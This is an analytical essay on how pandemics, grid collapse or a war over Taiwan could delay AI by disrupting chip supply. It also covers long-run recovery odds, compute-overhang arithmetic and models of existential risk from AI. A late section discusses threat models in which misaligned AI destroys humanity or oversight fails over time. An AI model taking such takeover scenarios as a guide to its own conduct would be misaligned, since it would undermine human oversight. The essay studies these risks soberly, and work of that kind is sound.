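A pandemic would reduce the workforce but leave the machines intact. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilisational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity, about four billion people. She defines collapse as the simultaneous failure of nearly all of the world's critical systems, including power, water and industrial farming, for more than six months. Collapse in this sense is much less severe than the loss of industry and skills for decades.

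One expert told Rodriguez that some resilience researchers expect the world economy to break down once 40% of people have died or stopped working, though she couldn't find this claim in print. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilisation, also thinks collapse is likely at or below 50% mortality. He and others point to fragile global supply chains. Rodriguez disagrees, as did most of the experts she consulted. She finds it hard to imagine that four billion survivors with undamaged equipment couldn't keep critical systems running anywhere.

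The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, yet Europe's farms, towns and crafts survived. This gives Rodriguez some support, but medieval villages made most of what they needed. A chip fab relies on thousands of suppliers in dozens of countries, and a staff shortage at one of them could stop production. Fear could also keep far more people from work than the disease killed. A pandemic on this scale would probably set chip supply for AI back by some years, while small crews could keep models running in the surviving data centres. This is also a judgement, since no modern industry has lost half its workers.

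### Losing electricity and industry everywhere

If the power stayed off across the world, food shortages would soon be the main problem. Refineries and fertiliser plants need electricity, and tractors and lorries need fuel. The engineer David Denkenberger and colleagues have studied this scenario since the mid-2010s, considering solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and coordinated cyberattacks as possible causes.

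In 2024 Jessica Moersdorf, Denkenberger and others estimated that yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat would fall by 15–37% in the first year after a global infrastructure collapse, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticide. Once these ran out, yields would be 35–48% lower than today. The estimate extrapolates from a statistical model of how today's yields vary with such inputs, because no large country has had to farm modern crops without any of them. About a third of the world's crop calories now go to animals, so half a harvest could in principle feed most people. Getting the food to cities without fuel would be harder, and Denkenberger's proposals include draught animals and vehicles that run on gas from wood.

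No model supports the more alarming claim that nine out of ten Americans would die within a year of losing the national grid. A congressman took the figure from a novel and mentioned it at a congressional hearing in 2008, where the chairman of a commission on electromagnetic pulses said it was in the right range.

The long-term effects are even harder to estimate. Denkenberger and colleagues argued in 2021 that a worldwide loss of industry might end cooperation beyond the clan, perhaps for good, and compared the value of preparing for it with that of work on AI safety. Their result depended on who supplied the model's inputs. When they took some of the inputs from a poll of conference participants, they were about 88% confident that the 30 millionth dollar would do more good if spent on preparation than on AI safety. Their confidence was about 50% when one of the team supplied the inputs.

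### Rodriguez on recovery

Few people have studied whether industry would return after a worldwide collapse. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation where Rodriguez later worked, thinks she may have spent more time than anyone studying how humanity would recover. Her main text on the subject is a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later published with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong.

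There would very likely be survivors. Even if 99.99% of people died, 800,000 would be left, and she thinks extinction would still be fairly unlikely. She argues that small groups in different places don't all fail together. If each of *n* groups independently has a chance *q* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is *q*^*n*. Eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000 would face only a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction, even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If they lived in 80 groups of 100,000 with the same 99%, the chance would be 45%, though she thinks 99% is implausible for groups that large. She acknowledges that a worldwide nuclear winter would make the groups' fates less independent.

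Rodriguez starts her estimate of recovery time from how long farming and industry took to develop the first time. Farming arose independently in several places once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so she expects it to return within years. The industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think that Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, which would suggest that industry arises easily once markets grow large enough. Others think that Britain needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. Because one case can't settle this, she uses two averages for the time from farming to industry, 10,000 years as her best guess and 90,000 years if Britain's timing was very lucky.

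She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would be, given what the old civilisation left behind.

| Factor | Effect on speed | Her main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover goods and depleted resources | × 0.5–1.5 | Scrap metal, engines and generators to use or copy; fewer easily reached minerals |
| Knowledge | × 1.1–2 | 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions and unlikely to be in a nuclear war |
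| Population | × 1.1–3 | Simple hygiene and medicine would let numbers grow faster than in early history |
| Institutions and values | × 5–10 | Some religious and political ideas have lasted for centuries or millennia |
| Rejection of technology | × 0.9–1 | She knows of no universal ban on a technology without a working substitute |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. (A footnote in the draft says that she added them, but only multiplication gives her result.) This shortens her best-guess average from 10,000 years to 100–3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate from 90,000 years to 1,000–33,000 years.

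The best-guess range depends more on her estimate for institutions and values than on any other factor, though she calls that estimate very speculative. Without it, the range would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her evidence is also a little circular, because institutions can speed up a recovery only if they last until it happens, and the slower estimates run to thousands of years.

The evidence for the other factors is more concrete. Civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators from car alternators, and prisoners of war made radios out of razor blades and pencils. With crop rotation, fertiliser and simple machines, one farm worker could feed five other people. Researchers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. About eight such windmills would, on average, produce as much energy as one copy of a trillion-parameter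 model uses on H100s, though running the model would also require chips that still worked, and there might be none.

Rodriguez also mentions cases that count against her view. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, and Europeans mostly stopped making concrete for many centuries even though Roman concrete buildings were still standing around them. She replies that neither society had anything like modern libraries.

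She finally puts the odds of recovery at 97–99.99%. If recovery takes *T* years on average and nature would wipe out humanity at a constant rate *h* per year, the chance that recovery comes first is

*P* = 1/(1 + *hT*),

which comes very close to her figures. She takes *h* as 1 in 870,000, from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. With the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*, the limit on *h* is much weaker, at 1 in 14,000, and the odds for her slowest recovery fall from 97% to 32%. This second figure is probably too pessimistic, because 1 in 14,000 is an upper limit on the risk.

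But neither figure includes the possibility that people survive indefinitely without industrialising again. The calculation assumes that they would reindustrialise given enough time, which is much of what she set out to establish. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for far longer than any of her recovery times.

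### Fuels, institutions and what counts as recovery

MacAskill is similarly optimistic. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left eight million, he would put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%. He makes the case at length in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Haydn Belfield, who has also written on collapse, called an unrecoverable collapse unlikely in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a summary of MacAskill's chapter. These opinions aren't independent, because MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her research, and she drew heavily on conversations with Belfield and Dartnell.

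One objection is that industrial society has used up the easiest coal, oil and ore. Rodriguez replies that one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood. The mine depends on huge machines, so the comparison is better evidence of how much coal is left than of how fast survivors could dig it up. The comparison also uses 2018 data, and a collapse a century from now, or a second collapse after a first recovery, might leave much less. Rodriguez is far less confident about repeated recoveries.

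Expensive energy could prevent industrial recovery, not just slow it. Economic growth raises living standards only if it outpaces population growth, and one reader of her draft suggested that costly fuel might permanently prevent this. People would then stay close to subsistence, with nobody to spare for research. Knowledge of contraception or solar and wind power might help them escape, but nobody has modelled this scenario in enough detail to estimate its probability.

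The objection about institutions is that markets, courts and universities depend on trust between strangers, which years of fighting over food could destroy. Survivors might remember these institutions but be unable to rebuild them. Other readers thought Rodriguez was too pessimistic. One expected survivors to reach something like ancient Athens within a century and industrialize within another, because the slow part historically was inventing things that survivors would already know about. The point about inventions seems right, but the estimate assumes that rulers would invest steadily in projects that take generations.

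These estimates also use different meanings of recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* criticises writers on the subject for rarely defining the term, and proposes the point at which a civilisation regains technology just short of what it would need to cause its own collapse. Rodriguez estimates the return of industry, whereas MacAskill estimates a return to today's level. The difference is large for AI, because about 250 years passed between the start of Britain's industrial revolution and the first chips that could train a modern language model. Survivors with good books might need much less time, but a society with steam engines and a telegraph would still be far from making such chips.

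### How many people would have to die

It seems that a disruption short enough to spare most people also leaves the know-how intact, and that an event which erases the know-how does so by killing very large numbers of people. Suppose that chipmaking needs *m* specialities, each with *k* practitioners, and that everyone has the same independent chance *d* of dying. The chance that at least one practitioner of every speciality survives is

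(1 − *d*^*k*)^*m*.

The table takes *m* as 100.

| Practitioners per speciality | 50% of people die | 90% die | 99.9% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 60% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.5% |

On these assumptions, a pandemic that killed half of humanity would erase very little expertise. Skills with only a few dozen practitioners, like American bomb design in the 1980s, would be in danger at around 90% mortality, and more common skills only at mortality well above that. But counting a skill as preserved if one practitioner survives is a very low standard, because the survivors would also have to find each other, stay fed and train successors.

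At 90% mortality, more than seven billion people would die, mostly from hunger, disease and violence, and many of them slowly. The survivors would have lost nearly everyone they knew. Even the milder cases are worse than anything in recorded history. A pandemic with 50% mortality would kill about fifty times as many people as the Second World War.

The pattern has exceptions because some specialists are concentrated in a few places. Many of those who make and run lithography machines live near ASML's headquarters in the Netherlands or near the fabs in Taiwan. A war that killed a few hundred thousand people in those areas could destroy skills that would be safe according to the formula. But the rest of the world would still have its universities and industry, so people could relearn those skills, much as China is now trying to learn EUV lithography.

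Skills can also disappear without any deaths, as the makers of Fogbank found. If chip production stopped for decades because trade had broken down, engineers would retire or change jobs. If a third of them left each decade and no one new were trained, about 30% would remain after 30 years. A long supply setback could therefore lead to the loss of an industry, though governments and companies would have a strong motive to restart production well before then.

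## Estimates of how long a disruption would delay AI

Forecasts of AI progress mostly leave out wars and other disasters. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that forecasters should at least note the omission and say how likely they think such events are. The few people who have included a disruption in their forecasts estimated either the chance that it would delay AI past a given date or the number of years it would delay AI.

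### Ten conditions for 2043

The most detailed attempt at an estimate, now mainly of historical interest, is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

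| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
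| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of them (product) | 0.4% | 41% |

War, pandemic and depression would all be accidental setbacks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that none of them would make AI miss the deadline at 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one would. Without these risks, their final estimate of the chance of AI meeting the deadline would rise only from 0.4% to 0.67%.

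The war figure is based on other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median chance of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. At a constant risk, that becomes 1 − 0.86³ ≈ 36% over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also considered forecasts of war between great powers, and they expected rival states to become more likely to attack as AGI approached. They settled on a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past that year, which gives a 30% chance of a delay past 2042 caused by war.

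They gave natural and engineered pandemics a 5% chance each of causing such a delay. One study they used implied an 18% chance by 2043 of a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu, but they thought vaccines might arrive quickly or the delay might be short. They counted one depression in about 200 years of American history that had clearly slowed invention, which suggested a 10% chance of another in 20 years. They assumed half of such depressions would delay AGI long enough to matter.

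These are all probabilities of missing a date, so the figures for 2100 are lower even though they allow more time for wars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that AI development could stop for decades and still finish before 2100. Their 30% is therefore not an estimate of how likely the world is to lose its chip industry.

### Objections to the multiplication

Commenting on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic addressed as Paul called the paper's case unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it required too many separate things to go right. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and better AI can make up for clumsy robots. He compared the paper's method to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities exceeds its average at 1 in 32, on the assumption that each quantity must exceed its own average. If the quantities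 vary symmetrically, the correct chance is 1 in 2.

He made the same objection about disasters. A war makes AGI harder to build but not impossible, so he thought a forecaster should add up the delays and see whether the total passes the deadline. The forecasters replied that their probabilities already depended on the earlier steps, and that they had counted only wars long or severe enough to delay AGI beyond 2043. They also expected AGI to come late in the period if it came at all, so a delay of even a few years would often make it miss the date.

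A simple example shows how much depends on that last assumption. Suppose that, without a war, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the 16 years from 2027 to 2042, and that an early war would delay it by five years. AGI would then miss the deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last five of those years, a chance of 5/16, or 31%. If AGI could arrive only in the last six years, the chance would be 5/6, or 83%. The 75% estimate therefore depends on when AGI is expected to arrive without a war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this, and advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to reduce the odds of derailment substantially.

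AI has since advanced much faster than their estimates for the early conditions implied. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when they made those estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, three years later. This makes the 60% for algorithms look too low, and probably the 40% for learning as well, although tests of software tasks reveal little about robots.

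If the first three conditions were certain, the combined probability of all the conditions would rise from 0.4% to about 10%. Faster progress is also a reason to lower the derailment estimates, because it leaves less time for a war to start and more time to recover before 2043. The superforecasters' five-year forecast period ended in July 2026 without a war over Taiwan, though they had always thought peace much more likely. For someone who expects AGI around 2030, a 30% chance that war delays it past 2042 is too high.

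### What a war over Taiwan would cost

Taiwan was the largest single source of that 30%. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost the world $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of its output, in the first year. *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, which Bloomberg Economics published two years earlier, put the cost at $10 trillion. The 2026 analysis estimated that a blockade without a war would cost 5.3% of world output. Both 2026 estimates assume that the crisis lasts a year, but Bloomberg Economics thought a war of a few months more plausible and expected any blockade to end much sooner than a year.

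Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% of its capacity for less advanced ones. The economists assumed that factories would cut their output in proportion to the chips they lacked. In a blockade, production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 60%. In a war it would fall by 75%, because fighting and export bans would also disrupt chipmaking elsewhere.

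AI developers would probably lose more than 62% of their supply. Virtually all chips for the leading AI models come from Taiwan, according to Lawfare. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, whose economy would shrink by 23% in the war scenario. The economists also warned that a stock-market crash and a slump in AI investment could make the damage worse than they modeled. Much less money would then be available for rebuilding.

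The estimates cover only the first year and don't include the time needed to rebuild. If a blockade left the fabs standing, exports could still take months to restart, since the fabs might have sat idle without essential supplies. The blockade would be a supply setback only if it or its after-effects lasted for years. A war could destroy the fabs. The war scenario also leaves out nuclear weapons and attacks on the American or Chinese mainland, either of which could do far more damage.

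Bloomberg Economics considered both a war and a total blockade unlikely for now. When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The article called the 22% estimate a little high. Even half of the 37% estimate would be high enough to include in a forecast for the 2030s.

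### A scenario in which the war slows AI

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) describes, in roughly half-yearly steps, how such a war might affect AI. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics. Yitz meant the timeline to be semi-plausible but did not consider it the most likely future. The "optimistic" in the title is partly a joke, since the story includes a depression and an invasion.

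In the story, a trade war cuts American AI companies off from most Taiwanese chips. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant to keep China from taking it. The United States and China both rush to build replacements, which will take more than four years even under the most optimistic projections. The leading American company still has the world's largest cluster, but it can't train a model more than about ten times larger than its existing ones.

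Better methods keep AI improving for a while. A Chinese model triples the speed of research. Its developers had hoped for more, but thousands of copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. By late 2027 progress has become very slow, and the cost of computing has fallen by only half in a year. Yitz ends by hoping that campaigners might persuade two world leaders to limit new fabs until AI is safe.

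One of the people behind *AI 2027* replied that the scenario was the best alternative they had received so far, but that it ended too soon, because it showed why AGI might not arrive in 2027 and left out what would happen in 2028 and 2029. Another reader expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI by 2030 or earlier anyway, with neither able to pause for safety work because the other would overtake it. For this estimate, the reader assumed that the United States would make no chips and that China would add computing power at a steady rate. The reader called the estimate oversimplified and compared it with figures from ChatGPT, which is weak support.

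A war might speed AI up. A participant in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* guessed there was a 20% chance that an invasion would make AGI by 2043 more likely. If leaders came to see AI as decisive during the war, they might start secret crash programmes. They might also bomb each other's fabs and data centres, which would slow AI down much further.

### From 20 months to 15 years

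Estimates of how long chipmaking would take to recover differ by a factor of nine. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion of world microprocessor production falling to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". In that discussion, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association thought the industry would be at least a decade behind if it lost Taiwan's engineers as well as the fabs there.

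Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a delay of years rather than decades. Other fabs would have no spare capacity, and designers would have to adapt their chips to a new manufacturing process and wait for the fab to learn to make them reliably. AI companies would also have to outbid Apple and other rich customers for the remaining production.

The lower figure is probably too short for AI, because matching TSMC's technology in a few fabs is much easier than matching its output, and other firms would also have to replace its advanced packaging. But 15 years at early-2000s levels seems too pessimistic. Bloomberg Economics puts 38% of the most advanced capacity outside Taiwan, and TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona. When a LessWrong commenter claimed that losing TSMC would easily set chipmaking back by ten years or more, another objected that there were also fabs elsewhere. The first replied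 that the best fabs were still in Taiwan and that a war would badly disrupt Japan and South Korea too.

Losing the engineers would probably delay AI more than losing the buildings. TSMC took about three and a half years to start production in Arizona, even with experienced staff from Taiwan and an intact supply chain. A delay of four or five years is therefore a reasonable guess if most of the engineers survive and can work abroad, and a decade is plausible if not.

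### From lost compute to lost years

A five-year gap in chip production would not necessarily delay AI by five years, because researchers can get more out of the chips they have. Effective compute combines the two. It is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on it. Suppose a disaster leaves a share *s* of the hardware and all of the methods, and that effective compute then grows by a factor *g* each year. It regains its old level after *t* years, when *s* · *g*^*t* = 1. Taking logarithms gives

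*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*).

If hardware grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, *g* is 15. If hardware stops growing and only methods improve, *g* is 3.

| Share of compute left | *g* = 15 | *g* = 9 | *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10% | 0.85 years | 1.05 years | 2.1 years |
| 1% | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

If 90% of all compute were lost, making it up would take only ten months at the fastest rate. One reason to consider a loss that leaves about 10% is that training on older generations of chips might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much, as Yadav and Reason estimated in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre. At that cost, a developer with the same budget and only old chips would have 5–10% of the compute it could otherwise buy.

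Both growth rates are disputed. The fivefold rate for hardware is an assumption. The world's stock of AI chips only tripled in the year to the end of 2025, and the middle column uses that slower rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that methods improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. At that rate, the time needed to recover from a 90% loss through better methods alone would fall to 1.8 years.

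The larger problem is that researchers need chips to improve their methods, since they have to test new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard economic model of research,

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ,

where *A* is the efficiency of methods, *E* is the compute available for experiments, λ is how strongly research responds to that compute, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, methods in this model improve at a rate proportional to the growth of *E*. If compute grows half as fast, so do methods, and if compute stops growing, their rate of improvement gradually falls towards zero.

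The *g* = 3 column therefore underestimates the delay. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and a disaster cuts experimental compute to a tenth. The rate of improvement immediately falls to 0.1^0.5, or about a third, of what it was. Methods then improve by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3, and making up the loss takes about six and a half years instead of two. It would take even longer as the easier ideas ran out. Developers could shorten the delay by moving chips from customers to research, but they would lose revenue.

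The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked one of its predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Time horizons rose with compute along roughly the same line in both families, flattening a little at the top. This result is consistent with the model but doesn't test the claim that methods depend on experimental compute. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. If that is possible, a chip shortage would delay AI by much less than the model predicts.

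### Losing the flow and losing the stock

A loss of chip production can do more harm than a loss of installed chips. The installed stock tripled during 2025, so chips added that year made up two-thirds of the total at the end. If a disaster had destroyed 90% of the stock in January but spared the factories, the year would still have ended with 70% of the actual total, provided builders could find room and power for the new chips. If the disaster had instead spared the stock but stopped production for the year, the year would have ended with a third of the actual total.

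Destroyed chips are a one-off loss that matters less as the industry grows, whereas a halt in production stops that growth. The formula above overstates the harm from losing only existing chips, because it assumes that the industry restarts from a smaller base even though its factories are still running at full size. Power can also be short, but Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said AI companies lacked chips rather than power.

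For a halt in production, the delay follows from comparing two growth paths. If production stops for *T* years, hardware stays level instead of growing fivefold a year, so it ends up 5^*T* times smaller than it would have been. Once normal growth returns, at 15 times a year, AI remains behind schedule by

*T* · ln(5)/ln(15) ≈ 0.59*T*.

The last column below shows the delay if methods stop improving as well, which Whitfill and colleagues' model approaches in a long halt.

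| New chips stop for | Delay if methods keep improving threefold a year | Delay if methods also stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 4 years | 2.4 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 5.9 years | 10 years |
| 15 years | 8.9 years | 15 years |

If 9% of chips failed each year, failures during a four-year halt would add about seven weeks to the delay. The delay would be shorter if some fabs survived or if the industry grew faster while rebuilding than it had before.

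In Yitz's scenario, a four-year halt would delay superhuman AI from late 2027 to about mid-2030 if methods kept improving, or to late 2031 if they didn't. The earlier date is close to the reader's estimate of 2030. Both calculations rest on guessed growth rates, so their agreement is weak evidence, but it does support the complaint that the story ends too early. A ten-year setback to the chip industry would delay AI by about six to ten years.

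The delay also depends on how far away the goal is. If AI needed only ten times more effective compute to become dangerous, it would get there in 0.85 years normally and in 2.1 years on methods alone. The delay would be 15 months, even if the fabs never reopened. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* draws a similar conclusion about government policy: if powerful AI is close, changes to chip production come too late. (After discussion, its author conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter.)

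A slowdown in compute growth is enough to delay distant goals by years. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028 without any disaster. The model projects that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years late, because more of the work remains after growth has slowed.

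### How an overhang builds up

The same arithmetic explains compute overhang. Suppose a power failure takes 90% of the world's AI compute offline for a year, while methods still improve threefold. Effective compute is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 times its old level just before the power returns, and 3 times its old level once the chips are back. Capability gains that would normally take most of a year could then arrive in the time it takes to train and release a new model.

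The jump would still leave AI behind schedule, because effective compute would have reached 15 times its old level without the power failure. An overhang makes progress more sudden, but a given capability would arrive earlier than it would have without the disruption only if the shortage led researchers to methods they would otherwise have missed, or if the recovery brought more chips than the old trend would have.

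How sudden the jump is depends on how the compute comes back. Chips that were switched off can be running again within days, and lifting a blockade might release a stockpile of finished chips. If fabs were destroyed, new chips would arrive gradually as each fab reopened. If governments responded by building far more fabs, hardware might grow tenfold a year for a while instead of fivefold. Effective compute would then grow thirtyfold a year, and the overhang would show up as a few years of unusually fast progress.

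A shortage of chips for experiments would shrink any overhang. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.4 during the power failure, effective compute would rise from 0.14 to 1.4 times its old level when the chips returned. The increase would still be tenfold, but AI would end up only slightly beyond where it had been a year earlier.

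## Arguments about whether a setback lowers the risk from AI

A disaster could delay advanced AI by six years or by six centuries. Whether the delay makes people safer depends on why AI was dangerous, who builds it the second time, and what they know by then.

### Four ways to survive AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive therefore has to say which premise fails, and how. They call each such explanation a survival story and describe four.

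| Survival story | What happens | Premise that fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | First | AI keeps improving, with a great deal of talent and money behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | First | Developers are in a race that no one of them can stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Second | Scarce resources and human attempts to control AI create conflict |
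| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI systems that do have such goals | Second | Small risks of failure add up over time |

They consider a period of a few thousand years. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

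Any one of the four stories is enough to prevent destruction, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Each story's chance of success is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It is about 66% if each has a 10% chance of success, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

A collapse of infrastructure would block the first premise without fitting either kind of plateau. In a technical plateau, researchers never work out how to build dangerous AI, whereas the survivors of a collapse might know how but have no chips. In a cultural plateau, people decide to stop, but an accidental collapse, such as one caused by a solar storm, involves no such decision. Cappelen and colleagues mention a borderline case, in which AI research stalls because of a lack of funding or researchers'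 attitudes, and let readers classify it as they like. A collapse is further from both definitions, because it could happen when scientific progress, funding and attitudes were all favourable to AI.

Most setbacks are also far too short to count as a plateau. A 15-year gap in chip production is 0.5 per cent of 3,000 years. A setback would block the first premise for the whole period only if industry never recovered, or took about as long to recover as in the slowest of Rodriguez's best-guess estimates, 3,700 years.

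A world without industry for thousands of years would probably have a drastically smaller population, which Cappelen and colleagues would count as destruction if AI had caused it. It would also be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently lost most of its prospects. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide collapse before anyone builds dangerous AI, and a 3% chance that people never recover from it (the pessimistic end of Rodriguez's own range). The chance of a plateau by this route is then 0.3%. If AI would otherwise have a 6.25% chance of destroying humanity, the possibility of permanent collapse lowers that risk to 6.23% but adds a 0.3% risk of its own, so total existential risk rises to 6.53%. A permanent collapse can never lower the total, because it replaces a possible existential catastrophe with a certain one.

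The missing case bears on an objection from Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, that the list of stories may be incomplete. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. People would survive there without any plateau, and without aligning or overseeing every system themselves. Anyone who overlooks a way of surviving will overestimate the risk. Dung argues that adding a fifth category for "everything else" wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He would treat the four-story calculation as an upper bound on the risk. The more traditional method starts from specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it overlooks some dangers and gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper one,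 at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AI systems as a fifth story. They agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has thought of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying away, and it would be odd if the friend had a completely different one.

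Leaving out a story with a chance *s* of success makes the estimate too high by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so the true risk is half the estimate only if *s* is 50%. Permanent collapse is an omission of the kind Dung describes, but its chance in the example above is 0.3%, so leaving it out has little effect on the estimate. Rival AI systems could be a much larger omission. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge, in reply to another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over their AI race without ever building powerful AI. They set out to list the ways of surviving AI and leave aside other ways humanity might fail to survive.

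### A setback after people have survived advanced AI

If industry does recover, somebody will probably build advanced AI again. MacAskill's model of rerun risk, or Sisyphus risk, begins with a civilisation that has already come through the arrival of superintelligence. Let *p*₁ be the probability of an existential catastrophe in this first run. Let *q* be the probability that a civilisation that has survived it then suffers a disaster that sets its technology back by at least a century, and let *p*₂ be the probability of an existential catastrophe in the second run. A catastrophe in the second run requires people to survive the first, suffer the setback and then fail, so the total risk is

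*P* = *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) · *q* · *p*₂.

| Case | *p*₁ | *q* | *p*₂ | Added by the rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk in both runs | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.9 points | 10.9% |
| More dangerous rerun | 5% | 10% | 20% | 1.9 points | 6.9% |
| All existential risks together | 17% | 10% | 17% | 1.4 points | 18.4% |

The second row illustrates MacAskill's own view that a rerun would be more dangerous than the first run. In that row, the added risk is nearly 40% as large as the original risk. The third row uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of total existential risk over the next hundred years, which is about one in six.

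Rerun risk changes the ranking of dangers more than the total risk. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of superintelligence would cause a setback, and a 10% risk in the rerun. This adds 0.5 percentage points, which makes nuclear war six times as important as it would be from the direct risk alone.

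One objection is that an aligned superintelligence would prevent such disasters, so *q* should be close to zero. MacAskill thinks this is too optimistic about how quickly one trusted system could protect the whole world. For some decades several rival states might each control powerful AI, and AI could make biological weapons cheaper to produce. One reader of his draft replied that robots don't catch diseases or depend on farms, and that a handful of AI systems could hold the tacit knowledge of nearly every trade. On this view, a 10% chance that a pandemic causes a setback is too high once there are capable robots. That seems right for a world where robots already run most of the economy, but it is less persuasive for the years before that, when defences against engineered diseases might still be weak.

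Setbacks could also happen more than once. Suppose every run carries the same *p* and *q*, and let *E* be the probability that some run eventually ends in catastrophe. After a setback, civilisation is back where it started and faces *E* again, so *E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*, which gives

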